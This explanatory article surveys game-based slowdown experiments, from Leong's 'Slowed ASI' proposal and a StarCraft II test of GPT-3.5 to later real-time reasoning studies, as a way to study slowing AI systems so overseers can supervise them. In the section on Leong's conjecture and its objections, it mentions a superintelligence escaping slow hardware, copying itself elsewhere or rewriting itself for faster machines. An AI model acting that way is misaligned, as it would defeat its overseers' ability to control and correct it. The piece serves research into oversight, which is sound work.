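# Simple Games as Cheap Testbeds for Experiments on AI Capability and Speed

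## What is a slowdown experiment, and why run one in a game?

A slowdown experiment makes an agent think or act more slowly, leaves the rest of the agent unchanged, and measures how far its performance falls. In a competitive game, it finds the ratio of speeds at which a slowed strong player and a weaker player at full speed are evenly matched. Chess players know an informal version of this. A grandmaster with one minute on the clock will usually beat a beginner who has an hour, but would lose to another grandmaster with the same handicap.

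Researchers in AI safety care how much slowing a system weakens it, because future AI systems may surpass the people who supervise them, and speed is one of the few properties that supervisors might be able to turn down from outside. Slowing a system is a useful control if its strength falls steeply and regularly with speed, but it helps little if a strong system stays well ahead even at a tenth of its normal speed. Games are convenient for testing this because they have clear results and allow any number of rematches.

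### Agents, environments and two kinds of compute

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and reward. The *agent* is whatever chooses the actions. The *environment* is everything the agent acts on, which in a game means the board, the rules and usually the opponent. An *episode* is one complete run, from the opening position to the result. The agent's *policy* is its rule for turning what it observes into an action, and in modern systems it is usually a neural network. During training, the agent plays many episodes and receives a reward, often +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The training algorithm adjusts the policy to make the choices that led to reward more likely. In *self-play*, the opponent is a copy of the agent, so it gets harder to beat as the agent improves, and training doesn't require human games.

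A policy can choose a move immediately, with a single pass through its network, or it can guide a search that looks ahead. In *tree search*, the program tries candidate moves, the opponent's possible replies, and its own replies to those, then picks the move whose continuations look best. AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, combines the two. Its network identifies plausible moves and estimates who is winning, and the search uses this output to decide where to look deeper. Training then adjusts the network to better match the search results and the actual outcomes of the games. Given only the rules, AlphaZero reached superhuman strength in chess, shogi and Go.

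*Training compute* is the computation spent on learning, and *test-time compute* is the computation spent on choosing a move during play. A slowdown acts on test-time compute. Halving AlphaZero's time per move roughly halves the number of positions it can examine but doesn't change what its network has learned. A policy that answers in a single pass has hardly any test-time compute to cut, so the experimenter can only make it act late or less often.

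Whether a delay hurts a player depends on the environment. A *synchronous* environment, such as chess without a clock, waits for the agent's action before it changes, so a slow player loses nothing. A *real-time* environment keeps changing while the agent decides, and applies a default action (typically "do nothing") if none has arrived. The experimenter can also write the speed difference into the rules as an *action ratio*, the number of actions one player can take for each action of the other. At 1:2, the slowed player moves once for every two moves by its opponent. The ratio is not measured in seconds, so it does not depend on which computer ran the match.

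### Measuring strength with Elo

Finding the point where two players draw level requires a scale of strength. The usual one is Elo, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess. If one player's rating is D points above the other's, the formula for its expected score is

P(win) = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a draw counts as half a win. With D = 0 the players split the games evenly. With D = 200 the stronger one should score 1/(1 + 10^(−0.5)), or about 76%, and with D = 400 about 91%. Experimenters mostly use the formula in the other direction, to turn a win rate into a rating difference: D = 400 × log10(P/(1 − P)). A player who wins three games in four is 191 points stronger.

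A slowdown experiment tries to measure how much extra skill a player needs to make up for being slower. As an invented example, suppose a player leads by 200 points at equal speed and loses 100 points each time its speed halves. It would be even with its opponent at a quarter of the opponent's speed. With another 100 points of skill, it would be even at an eighth.

Elo has two weaknesses here. The formula gives a player who wins every game an infinite lead, so lopsided matches set only a lower limit on the rating difference, and the useful information comes from fairly even matches. Elo also assumes transitivity, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C by a margin that follows from the other two. Rock-paper-scissors strategies break this assumption, and slowed players could too. A slow player that relies on fixed defences might hold off a fast attacker but lose to a patient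 opponent of middling speed, and then no single number would describe its strength. The remedy is to play every pairing instead of inferring some of the results.

### Leong's conjecture

The slowdown idea entered the discussion of AI safety in 2024 with a post by Lester Leong, *Slowed ASI*. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. He started from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's division of superintelligence into three forms: a system can be superhuman because it thinks better, because it thinks faster, or because many copies of it work together. Leong wrote this as a product:

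Total intelligence = quality × speed × number of agents

If that is right, a developer could raise the quality of a system's thinking, cut its speed by the same factor or more, and keep its overall power within what people can handle. He gives the example of a plant whose biological processes take 30 or 40 years to work out a theory as good as Einstein's relativity, which took Einstein about ten. People would have decades to inspect the plant's theory as it took shape.

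Other researchers had already explored changing the number of agents. Paul Christiano's iterated amplification uses a group of weaker, aligned agents to align a single smarter one, and Eliezer Yudkowsky had doubted that alignment would hold when going from one agent to many. Leong turned to the remaining factor, speed, and proposed running the AI on DNA computers, oscillating chemical reactions, enzymes or biological membranes, because these have a physical speed limit that nobody could later remove. Training would begin on ordinary fast hardware and finish on the slow hardware.

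Treating total intelligence as quality times speed is a strong assumption, because it implies that a tenfold gain in quality exactly cancels a tenfold loss of speed, whatever the starting level. Elo ratings provide a way to check this. If the odds of winning equal the ratio of the two players' total intelligence, each halving of a player's speed halves that player's odds and lowers the rating by 400 × log10(2), or about 120 points, no matter how slow the player already is. The rating therefore falls in a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the speed ratio. (If the odds follow some power of the ratio instead, the line is still straight but has a different slope.) A measured curve that bends would mean that speed and quality do not trade off as the product requires. Quality has no unit of its own, so the formula is hard to test in settings without scores. In a game, the rating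 at equal speed can stand in for quality.

The conjecture resembles an older and less promising idea, keeping a dangerous AI under control by running it on a slow computer. Leong distinguished the two in a follow-up later that year, *AI Alignment via Slow Substrates*. He argued that slow hardware alone is a form of "AI in a box", since a superintelligence with unlimited time will eventually escape and move itself to faster machines. He claims instead that a slowdown can let weaker overseers supervise the system effectively *within a fixed period*, with the help of schemes such as iterated amplification or scalable oversight (methods that help people judge work they could not assess unaided). Both plans could use the same hardware, but in Leong's, people use the time gained to check and correct the system, so the plan depends on how well they do this.

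### Objections

One reader of *Slowed ASI* grouped the idea with proposals to restart AI development along a safer path, and thought such proposals had little chance of succeeding while progress was fast and hard to stop. The objection holds against Leong's argument, because a developer who accepts a slow substrate gives up an advantage that its competitors keep.

The same reader pointed out that it would be easier to slow an AI down on standard computers. On exotic hardware, the AI could not simply copy itself elsewhere or raise its own speed, though it might write a version of itself for conventional machines. Leong agreed that ordinary computers would do for a test, but doubted that they could be slow enough for actual use. Better algorithms might one day run a model as capable as GPT-4 on hardware from the 1980s, and pocket calculators had overtaken the best mental calculators long before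 that. He also worried that an AI could more easily escape from a slow environment simulated on a fast machine. Better algorithms would also weaken his own proposal, because a chemical computer limits the number of operations per second, while a better algorithm gets more thought out of each operation on any hardware.

Leong raised a deeper objection to his own argument. Chimpanzees with a million years to think would not arrive at relativity, so perhaps no slowdown helps once the gap in quality is large enough. Alternatively, he suggested, there may be a threshold at general intelligence. Minds below it would never catch up, but any mind above it, including a human one, could match a much better mind given enough extra time. He had no evidence for either reading.

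A real-time game can settle only part of this. As *AI Alignment via Slow Substrates* notes, any player loses to a weaker one if the slowdown is severe enough, because its actions per minute approach zero. The rules therefore guarantee a crossing point where the weaker player starts to win, so finding one proves little. Measuring how that point moves as the gap in quality grows is more informative. If doubling the Elo gap requires only a modest further slowdown, slowing a stronger AI could be useful to overseers. If the required slowdown soon becomes so extreme that the stronger player barely acts, the chimpanzee argument looks stronger.

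### From StarCraft to tic-tac-toe

In the exchange about ordinary computers, Leong suggested placing a stronger model in a slow environment and a weaker one in a fast environment, to see whether the weaker model could supervise the stronger on a task where it would fail if both ran at the same speed. But he began with a contest in StarCraft II, a real-time strategy game in which players build an economy and an army simultaneously, without turns and usually with hidden information. He found that a language model lost to the easiest built-in opponent once he had delayed its replies enough.

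He used this kind of game because it has well-defined goals, demands both small-scale and large-scale planning, and does not stop while a player thinks. He added that an adversarial game is a relevant analogy because a misaligned superintelligence would be an adversary. This last reason is the weakest, because a player can beat an opponent without understanding it, while an overseer has to understand and judge a system's work. *AI Alignment via Slow Substrates* leaves supervision itself for a later proof of concept.

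A commenter on that post, probably the writer Gwern Branwen, thought the question was worth asking but that StarCraft was a poor choice of game. They recommended replacing delays in seconds with action ratios, so that an experimenter could easily test ratios such as 3:2 or 1:2 and fit a curve of Elo against ratio. (The comment's sample figures, a win ratio of 1:3 and a gap of 500 Elo points, were only illustrative and are inconsistent, since 500 points corresponds to odds of nearly 18 to 1.) Leong answered that this would require two language-model agents to play each other, which his software did not support in real time. He added that StarCraft actions take different lengths of time, so counting them might not be a fair comparison. The commenter thought that having to worry about whether a computer could run two copies of the game fast enough was a sign that StarCraft was the wrong game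 for the experiment.

The alternative was to train agents from scratch at all speed ratios at once, partly because an agent that has never practised at a slow speed may play worse at that speed than it could with training. That much training is practical only if the game is very simple. The commenter suggested "something like a large tic-tac-toe board, or perhaps a continuous Pong", and expected a few graphics processors to be enough to train competent players at widely differing ratios and to fit scaling laws, which are formulas that predict performance from a quantity such as compute.

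Such a game might only need to be a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the agent sees the full current state, and that state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of what happens next. StarCraft II is closer to a partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which the agent sees only part of the state and must infer the rest from past observations.

Speed works differently in the two games. In tic-tac-toe, the faster player could place two marks for every one its opponent places. This requires a large board, because on the ordinary three-by-three grid the faster player can win on its second turn. It takes the centre on its first turn, the opponent's single mark can block only one of the four lines through the centre, and two more marks complete another line. Pong, the 1972 video game in which two paddles return a ball, has motion instead of turns, so an experimenter can let one paddle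 change direction less often than the other by any factor, including fractional ones.

Leong defended using StarCraft II over something simpler. He argued that it gives agents enough freedom of action and strategy to develop unexpected behaviour, and that it is popular enough for human evaluators to follow and judge what an agent is doing. Both are advantages for studying supervision, and tic-tac-toe gives agents much less freedom. He also asked the commenter to name any MDPs or POMDPs that would suit the purpose better.

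## What did the StarCraft II slowdown experiment find?

Leong's agent won every game against StarCraft II's weakest built-in opponent at normal speed, and lost every game when its replies took six times as long. The effect is clear, but the experiment was small, and several features of the set-up make it unclear what the scores measure.

### How the experiment worked

Leong wanted an agent whose reasoning he could slow down during play. Developers could not interfere with the reasoning of OpenAI's o1-preview, the only major reasoning model at the time. He instead used an older OpenAI model, GPT-3.5 Turbo 16k, with a prompt that made it write out its reasoning before deciding.

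A language model cannot play StarCraft II directly, since it reads and writes text. Ma, Mi and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Play StarCraft II*, had built an interface for this purpose, TextStarCraft II. It works in a loop:

1. A program reads the state of the game and writes a short text report on resources, units, buildings, work in progress, research and visible enemies.
2. Fixed rules shorten each report, and the program combines several of them into one summary.
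3. The model receives the summary. It describes the situation, guesses the enemy's strategy, suggests improvements and ends with a list of commands, such as "build pylon".
4. The program extracts the commands, puts them in a queue and carries them out in order.

The model makes only the large decisions. Scripts choose where each building goes and which enemy each soldier attacks.

With this interface, GPT-3.5 won 11 of 20 games against the Level 5 built-in opponent. There are ten levels, and the top three cheat. In a separate test of prompts, Ma and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 won every game at Levels 1 to 3, 84% at Level 4, 50% at Level 5 and 8% at Level 6.

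Leong added an artificial delay to each of the model's replies. He did not change the model's weights, so he treated the quality of its thinking as constant. Replies took 6.153 seconds on average without the delay, so a "100% slowdown" adds 6.153 seconds and a 200% slowdown adds 12.306 seconds.

The game also had to keep running while the model generated its response, or the delay would have had no effect. TextStarCraft II can either pause for the model or keep running, and according to Leong, the published win rates came from games that paused. When he let the game keep running, the win rate against Level 5 fell from about 50% to zero, even without any added delay. He therefore ran the main experiment against Level 1, "Very Easy", with ten games at each setting.

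| Slowdown | Average reply time | Wins | 95% interval for the true win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.2 s | 10/10 | 72–100% |
| 100% | 12.3 s | 10/10 | 72–100% |
| 200% | 18.5 s | 9/10 | 60–98% |
| 300% | 24.6 s | 7/10 | 40–89% |
| 400% | 30.8 s | 2/10 | 6–51% |
| 500% | 36.9 s | 0/10 | 0–28% |

### What the scores can support

The last column gives Wilson intervals, a standard small-sample estimate of the range in which the true win rate probably lies. The ranges are wide because each row has only ten games. Even so, luck cannot plausibly explain the difference between the first row and the last. If the delay made no difference, a split of ten wins to none would turn up about once in 90,000 tries. The evidence for the steepest single drop, from seven wins to two, is much weaker. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives about a 7% chance of a gap at least that large between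 two equally good players. The agent probably stops winning most of its games at around four or five times its normal reply time, but the scores don't show whether its win rate falls steadily or suddenly.

The drop looks too steep for the simplest reading of Leong's product of quality, speed and number of agents, in which doubling the reply time halves the odds of winning. On that reading, an agent that wins nine games in ten at three times its normal reply time has odds of 9 to 1, so at five times normal it should have odds of 5.4 to 1 and win about 84% of its games. Leong's agent won two in ten. The six scores fit much better if the odds fall with something like the eighth power of the reply time. Elo would then still fall in a straight line against the logarithm of reply time, but about eight times as steeply.

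A threshold would also fit the results. The commenter who later recommended simpler games suggested that some events may start and finish between two of the agent's actions, too quickly for it to affect them. If an attack can destroy a base before the agent responds, a better plan doesn't help. In that case, the point at which GPT-3.5 began to lose may depend mostly on how long an early attack lasts in StarCraft II.

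Leong varied the delay for only one model against one opponent, so his main results cannot show how the crossing point moves as the gap in quality changes. The Level 5 games provide a rough second point. The agent could tolerate replies of about 25 seconds against Level 1, but not replies of six seconds against Level 5. This is the expected direction, but the built-in levels have no Elo ratings, so it is unclear how much stronger Level 5 is. The Level 5 comparison is also poorly controlled. The 50% comes from the earlier paper, and Leong doesn't say how many real-time games produced his 0%. Paused games on his own machine would have ruled out other causes, such as a different version of StarCraft II or a change in the model OpenAI was serving.

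### What the delay slowed down

The slowdown delayed the model's replies but not the scripts for placing buildings and choosing targets, which ran at full speed. The agent also kept carrying out queued commands while it waited for the model. One sample reply that Leong published contained ten commands, so a late reply did not immediately leave the agent idle. The delay mainly meant that each command was based on older information. As Leong put it, the agent "cannot act on what it is too slow to observe". For example, it took too long to replace production buildings after losing a base.

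The model also did as much reasoning per reply at 500% slowdown as at 0%, whereas a chess player who is short of time has to think less about each move. Leong's experiment tests late decisions, and its results may not apply to hasty ones.

Leong claimed that the model made correct decisions at every step and lost only because it was slow. His log supports this only partly. Nearly 14 minutes into one of the lost games, GPT-3.5 had 12,120 unspent minerals, enough for 30 new bases, but its output still described the situation as the early game and counted 32 probes, which are workers, as its army. The commands that followed were reasonable, and slow replies would explain much of the hoard, since the agent could place fewer orders. But slowness does not explain the misreadings, because a delay does not change what the model writes about a given report. Leong also wondered whether a model with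 better reasoning could have anticipated the attacks, which cannot be determined from this experiment.

A reader noticed a probable bug in the interface. In one log, the program fails to build an assimilator, which collects gas, because there is no pylon, but the real game doesn't require one. Leong agreed, reported the bug to the framework's developers and planned a few new tests, but expected the win rates to change little. Another reader argued, mostly correctly, that a bug present at every speed doesn't affect the comparison. It could still change the speed at which the agent starts to lose, because an agent that replies every 30 seconds waits longer to correct a failed command than one that replies every six.

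The opponent was a fixed script, which does not change its plan when its enemy is slow. A human or a learning agent would soon discover that early attacks work, so the same delays might hurt performance more against such an opponent.

### Seconds or action ratios?

The commenter objected first to Leong's units, then to his choice of game. Leong's percentages are multiples of 6.153 seconds, GPT-3.5's average reply time on one company's servers in 2024, so the same percentage means a different delay for any other model. *World Models for Policy Refinement in StarCraft II* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 1.96 seconds per decision for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with a plain prompt. With a 500% slowdown, Qwen3-8B would take just under 12 seconds, roughly as long as GPT-3.5 took with a 100% slowdown.

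A delay measured in seconds also doesn't account for the opponent's speed. An agent that replies every 30 seconds is hopeless against someone who gives hundreds of commands a minute, but is at no disadvantage against another agent that is equally slow. An action ratio describes both sides' speeds with one number. The experimenter can measure how steeply Elo changes with that ratio and compare this with the gains from more training or a larger network. The commenter pointed out that anyone who starts with seconds will eventually have to convert them to a ratio.

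The practical obstacle Leong named, the lack of real-time matches between two language-model agents, may not be permanent. Calculating a ratio requires two such agents because TextStarCraft II keeps no detailed log of the built-in opponent's actions. Leong thought the real-time mode was missing probably because one computer has to run two copies of the game and the software has no code for network play. He estimated that a powerful enough machine could run both copies at 40 to 50 frames per second.

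He suggested handling actions of unequal length by weighting them, playing more games, or both. The problem is smaller if the ratio counts chances to act. For example, if one player may give a command every second and the other every two seconds, the ratio is 2:1 whatever they choose to do. The experimenter would also have to limit commands per turn, because a player who can queue ten at once is slowed less than intended.

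Changing the units would not remove the commenter's worry about agents that have never practised at a slow speed, or settle which game to use. Leong points out that human evaluators know StarCraft II, which is a real advantage. Ma and colleagues were able to recruit 30 players of master or grandmaster rank, and paid them 15 dollars each. Expert judges would be useful in a study of supervision, but they aren't needed to plot win rate against speed, because the game records who won.

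### StarCraft II agents since GPT-3.5

GPT-3.5 is now a historical baseline. When comparing it with later agents, level numbers are more reliable than level names, because sources name the built-in levels differently. Level 5 is "Harder" in the TextStarCraft II paper and "Hard" in Leong's post. Level 7 is the strongest opponent that does not cheat.

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SC2Arena and StarEvolve*, built a more demanding test in which models command individual units, play any of the game's three races and earn Elo ratings in matches against each other. The paper lists TextStarCraft II as lacking matches between agents, although both its developers and Leong describe such a mode. The team's own agent has a planner, an executor that turns plans into commands, and verifiers that send back faulty output for correction. With Qwen2.5-7B, another small open model, it won 55% of its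 games against Level 7, and further training on its own best games raised this to 73%. Before that training, the agent won less than 2% without the planner and the verifiers. Most of its strength therefore came from the program around the model, so a slowdown experiment that compares two models has to give both the same program.

Memory helps too. In *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning* (2026), a GPT-4 Turbo agent with a working memory won 75% of its games against Level 5, compared with 60% for the TextStarCraft II method with the same model.

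Few of these results show how speed affects play. Zhang and colleagues note that language-model agents typically pause the game at each decision, and theirs does too. They trained a model to predict the state of the game five seconds ahead, so that the agent can check a plan before acting on it. Against Level 7, Qwen3-8B on its own won none of 20 games and took 2.0 seconds per decision. Summaries of past events raised its win rate to 10% and its decision time to 6.3 seconds. With the predictions instead, it won 20% at 11.6 seconds, and with both it won 35% at 14.9 seconds. Each gain in win rate came with slower decisions, which did not hurt the agent because the game was paused. If the game kept running, an 11.6-second decision would arrive after the five seconds covered by the prediction had passed, and the model on its own might do better.

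None of these studies repeats Leong's series of delays, but at least one small, fast model has done well against some human players in real time. Ma and colleagues trained a version of Qwen with 1.8 billion parameters, small enough for a home computer, on records of GPT-3.5's games. In real time, it won all ten games against a beginner and five of ten against a player of Gold rank, a middling level, but lost every game to a grandmaster and to a professional. GPT-3.5 had been slightly stronger in paused games against Level 5, with 11 wins in 20 to the small model's eight. These results hint that the small model might be the stronger of the two in real time, but this is unproven because nobody played both against the same opponent under those conditions.

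The strongest real-time result comes from a system that pairs a fast model with a slower one. In *JEV-Star*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used JEV to choose the actions by picking one option from a list, which took a median of 0.42 seconds. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set the strategy about once per minute of game time, taking a median of 27.6 seconds. The game kept running while they worked, and the last valid plan stayed in force until a new one arrived. The pair won all four of its games at Levels 5 to 7, including two at Level 7, and lost one at Level 8, where the opponent has an unfair view of the map.

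JEV alone had failed to beat Level 2 within 20 minutes. It spent its minerals as soon as it could afford anything and never held more than 335. Because the interface hid options it couldn't afford, it never saw the option of a second base, which costs 400. Leong had concluded that "speed is all you need" in certain circumstances. This game is a counterexample, but it is only one game, and the interface partly caused the failure.

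The planner's reply time of 27.6 seconds is between the one at which GPT-3.5 won seven games in ten against the weakest opponent and the one at which it won two in ten. A slow model can evidently contribute to a strong player if something faster acts in the meantime. How much it contributes is uncertain, because the experimenters also improved the interface from one version to the next and tested the two versions against opponents of different levels. They ran no games with the planner alone, so *JEV-Star* does not show how well GPT-6 Astra would play if it had to make every decision at that speed.

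## How do you make a small game run on while the agent thinks, and what has that shown?

StarCraft II's timing is hard to change, but in a small game the experimenter can write the clock into the program in a few lines. The loop that researchers usually use to train and test agents is synchronous:

```
state = game.start()
while not game.finished:
    action = agent.think(state)             # no time limit
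    state = game.step(action)
```

The game changes only in the last line, which cannot run until the agent has chosen. The real-time loop adds a time limit and a fallback:

```
state = game.start()
while not game.finished:
    action = agent.think(state, limit=T)    # may return nothing
    if action is None:
        action = DEFAULT
    state = game.step(action)
```

The game takes a step every T units of time, whether or not the agent has finished thinking. An agent that hasn't finished can keep thinking during the next step, but it is then working from an old state. Halving T has the same effect as doubling the time the agent needs, so anyone who varies T is running a slowdown experiment, even if they only meant to build a better agent.

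The default action affects how much a delay hurts the agent. In Snake, a late agent keeps moving in the same direction and soon hits a wall, so a delay can be fatal. In a cooking game, it stands still and wastes only one step.

### Counting time in tokens or search steps

If T is a number of seconds, the result depends on the hardware, as Leong's did. If T is instead an amount of computation, anyone can repeat the run on different hardware and give the agent the same amount of thinking per step. In *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) count tokens, the fragments of words that a language model writes one at a time. Each of the three small games in their Real-Time Reasoning Gym advances one step whenever the agent has had time to produce a fixed number of tokens, between 4,000 and 32,000. For a program that searches a tree of moves, the natural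 unit is a simulation, one pass down the tree and back. In *Finding the Time to Think*, Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues (2026) advance their moving games by one frame for every 32 simulations.

A token clock assumes that every token takes equally long. Wen and colleagues checked this with DeepSeek's public service. Across all their runs, a straight-line fit, with 0.047 seconds per token plus a fixed 335 seconds, accounted for 99.86% of the variation in total running time. They then played the games against a real clock with six minutes per step, roughly the time that 8,000 tokens take at that rate. The agents ranked in the same order in every game as they had with the token clock. The fit alone would have been weak evidence for the assumption, because totals can hide a stall in a single step, but the games played against a real clock also support it.

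The games are also slow by these figures. Even at the highest time pressure, 4,000 tokens a step, the snake would move only about once every three minutes. The pressure is relative to a model that writes thousands of words before it acts.

Tokens are a poor unit for comparing different models, and Wen and colleagues warn against using them this way, because one model may split the same sentence into more tokens than another and larger models usually take longer to generate each token. An experimenter could still use tokens to slow each model relative to its own normal speed, but would need measured speeds or an action ratio to put a strong model and a weak one on the same scale.

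Other researchers measure the model's delay in real seconds but avoid running the game and the model at the same time. *OmniGameArena* (2026) pauses the game during each call to the model, measures how long the call took, and then moves the game forward by that amount before applying the action. *System1-Arena* (2026) also has a mode that feeds each model's measured delay into the game. An experimenter could first multiply that delay by any factor, which would give Leong's percentages without the waiting.

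A simulated clock can underestimate the harm done by a short delay. In *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap*, Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to aim and shoot in the video game Doom, which runs at 35 ticks per second, or 28.6 milliseconds per tick. The network usually decides in about 2 milliseconds, so rounding its delay to whole ticks predicted almost no loss. But when the game ran without waiting for the network, hit accuracy was 14.8 percentage points lower.

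To measure how much of the loss comes from waiting, the researchers compared the network with the scripted player that had taught it. They ran the script once without delay and once made it wait for a reply from the network's server before every decision. The difference between those two runs is the loss from waiting, and the remaining gap to the network is the loss from worse decisions. On a Windows computer, waiting lost 6.5 to 8.7 points and worse decisions lost 6.3 to 8.6. On a Linux computer that skipped fewer than one tick in a thousand, waiting caused no measurable loss, while worse decisions still lost 5.6 points. Most of the apparent loss from slowness had come from the Windows computer. A simulated clock removes this kind of noise, which helps when measuring strength against speed, but it can make a system look safer from delays than it will be in use.

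### Planning and reacting in three small games

In each game in the Real-Time Reasoning Gym, something different changes while the agent thinks. In Freeway, the agent crosses eight lanes of traffic and returns to the start if a car hits it. In Snake, apples appear and vanish, and a snake that chases the nearest one can trap itself. In Overcooked, the agent makes soup with a scripted partner who does not wait for it. Wen and colleagues can make each game harder by lengthening the shortest safe route, adding obstacles or extending the kitchen counter. They scored every run from 0 to 1 and played 32 runs per setting.

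The experiments compared three kinds of agent. The *reactive* agent uses DeepSeek V3, which answers without long reasoning, and chooses one action per step. The *planning* agent uses DeepSeek R1, which reasons at length and then produces a list of actions. While R1 reasons, the game continues with default actions. *AgileThinker* runs both models at once. R1 plans without interruption, and V3 starts near the end of each step and chooses the action based on the current state and whatever reasoning R1 has produced so far.

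At medium difficulty, the averages over the three games were as follows. (The middle rows average the published scores for each game.)

| Tokens per step | Reactive | Planning | AgileThinker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 0.39 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 16,000 | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 8,000 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| 4,000 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

The planning agent loses about a sixth of its score when its time is halved from 32,000 tokens to 16,000, and about six sevenths of what remains when it is halved again to 8,000. The score drops when plans go out of date. In Snake, R1 plans from the position when it started thinking, but by the time it finishes, the snake has moved and follows the plan into a wall. Some games have to run faster than others before the score drops. At 16,000 tokens, the planning agent had already fallen from 0.96 to 0.40 in Snake but still scored 0.90 in Freeway. In Overcooked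 it did better at 16,000 than at 32,000, probably by chance, since the 32 runs cover only eight different game seeds.

Wen and colleagues limited the reactive agent to 4,000 tokens per decision, so it always finished in time and its score stayed constant when the step got shorter. Its score did fall as the games got harder. With the step fixed at 8,000 tokens, it averaged 0.89 on easy settings and 0.15 on hard ones, while AgileThinker averaged 0.88 and 0.50.

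The table also shows the kind of crossing point that a slowdown experiment is meant to find. With plenty of time, the planner scores more than twice as much as the reactive agent, but it falls behind when the step shrinks to somewhere between 16,000 and 8,000 tokens. A repeat with the newer DeepSeek-V3.2 on hard settings gave similar results. As the step shortened, its planning agent averaged 0.81, 0.44, 0.06 and almost zero, while its reactive agent stayed at 0.42, so the two were nearly level at 16,000 tokens. However, the agents never played each other, and each was scored separately in games against traffic and walls.

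Leong's experiment tested only late decisions. Wen and colleagues tested hasty ones by cutting off R1's reasoning when its token budget ran out. With 4,000 tokens per decision, R1 averaged 0.01, far below V3, because it usually produced no valid action unless it had finished reasoning. In Overcooked, raising the budget to 8,000 tokens raised its score from zero to 0.66. On Freeway, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which has a built-in setting for how long it thinks, fell from 0.93 to 0.76, 0.09 and then zero as both its budget and the step shrank. It often overran the budget. At 4,000 tokens per step, both models scored slightly lower when hurried than when late. With more tokens per step, hurrying could work better. R1 averaged 0.29 hurried and 0.11 late at 8,000 tokens, and Gemini scored 0.76 hurried and 0.70 late at 16,000.

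AgileThinker held up much better, but running two models at once gives it an obvious advantage. Wen and colleagues therefore tested a version whose models take turns and share the same total number of tokens. It scored 0.72 in Freeway, 0.58 in Snake and 0.85 in Overcooked, close to the parallel version and well ahead of either model alone, so the extra computation explains little of the gain. Their claim that AgileThinker consistently wins is too strong at the highest time pressure. At 4,000 tokens per step it lost to the plain reactive agent in Snake, 0.42 to 0.48, and with DeepSeek-V3.2 it lost in Freeway and Overcooked, so old advice from a slow planner can be worse than none.

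### Letting the agent choose how long to think

A chess player with a clock moves quickly in simple positions and saves time for difficult ones. Muppidi and colleagues trained agents to do this in five games, with the agent choosing its own delay at each decision. Earlier work on real-time reinforcement learning had mostly fixed the delay in advance, which is simpler to handle because the action still on its way can be counted as part of the state.

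The agent uses an AlphaZero-style network. Without search, the network serves as the *reflex policy*, which gives a move in about two milliseconds. When the agent decides to think, it runs a *budgeted search* of one to four frames, at 32 simulations per frame. With a four-frame budget, the reflex policy plays the first three frames and the search result arrives on the fourth. The search therefore simulates the three reflex moves first, then looks for the best action in the resulting position. R1, by contrast, planned from a position that would be out of date by the time it answered.

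A third component, a small network called the *gate*, chooses the budget. Its inputs are the current state of the game, the planner's internal representation of it, and the planner's estimate of how well the game is going. Muppidi and colleagues trained the gate by reinforcement learning and left the planner unchanged. They didn't need to add a penalty for thinking, because thinking at the wrong moment already loses points in the game.

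This describes Pac-Man, Snake and a version of Tetris in which the piece drops one row per frame. In Speed Hex and Speed Go the board waits, as in chess, and every simulation takes one tick off the player's clock. A player whose clock runs out continues with the reflex policy alone. The gate beat every fixed budget and every hand-written rule:

| Game | Gate | Best baseline | What the baseline does |
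|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | 2370 | 2149 | always three frames |
| Tetris | 45.6 | 27.6 | always three frames |
| Snake | 16.54 | 14.91 | always one frame |
| Speed Hex | 0.58 | 0.46 | as much search as possible |
| Speed Go | 0.59 | 0.51 | always 64 simulations |

The first three rows are average game scores over 100 episodes. The last two are expected scores in matches against the other strategies, averaged over five clock settings.

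In Pac-Man and Tetris, the best fixed budget was three frames per search. An agent with this budget averaged 32 simulations per frame, the same as one that started a new search every frame, but it combined three frames' worth into one deeper search and acted by reflex until the search finished. In Snake, the fastest setting did best.

The gate's choices suggest why no single delay is best. In Tetris it chose a very short delay on a nearly empty board and two or four frames on a crowded one, where a badly placed piece does more harm. In Snake it chose longer delays when the body left few safe squares. Muppidi and colleagues describe this as deeper planning in dangerous or constrained states, but in their Pac-Man data the gate chose four frames when the nearest ghost was far off and only one when it was close. Thinking longer is more useful when a state is difficult but riskier when danger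 is close, and difficulty and danger do not always occur together.

The penalty for lateness can reverse the ranking of the players. In the main version of Speed Hex, always using 128 simulations was the best fixed budget. When Muppidi and colleagues changed the rules so that a player who overspent its clock lost immediately, that strategy became one of the weaker ones at small budgets, and the gate took 89% of the points against it on average. The gate could now win largely by managing its clock cautiously. Under such a rule, a comparison of strength and speed partly measures how often the slow player runs out of time.

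They also tested whether their simulated clock matched a real one. One graphics processor ran the game and the reflex policy while another ran the search, with no retraining. Across 45 combinations of game, processor and frame rate, scores mostly stayed close to the simulated ones. But in Tetris on the A40, the slowest of the three processors, the search went from missing 0.05% of its deadlines at eight frames per second to missing 51% at twelve. On the much faster H100, it missed 0.014% throughout. The test supports using simulated clocks for games with frames of around a tenth of a second, if the processor finishes well before its deadlines. Shin and colleagues found that occasional long delays mattered in Doom, where ticks are about a quarter as long.

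### Games in which slowness costs little

Slow reactions should be a disadvantage in a fighting game. In *For How Long Should We Be Punching?*, Nguyen, Driessens and Soemers (2026) trained agents to play Street Fighter II through FightLadder, a research interface to the game. The game runs at 60 frames per second, and they varied how many frames an agent had to continue each action before choosing another. They trained a separate agent for each setting and tested it in 100 games against the built-in opponent it had trained against.

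Agents that acted less often won more games. Those that acted every 4 frames won 74% of their games, those that acted every 8 frames won 89%, and those that acted every 16 or 60 frames (60 frames is one second) won all of them. Agents that could choose the interval themselves did about as well as those with a good fixed interval, and they mostly chose long intervals regardless of their health or distance from the opponent.

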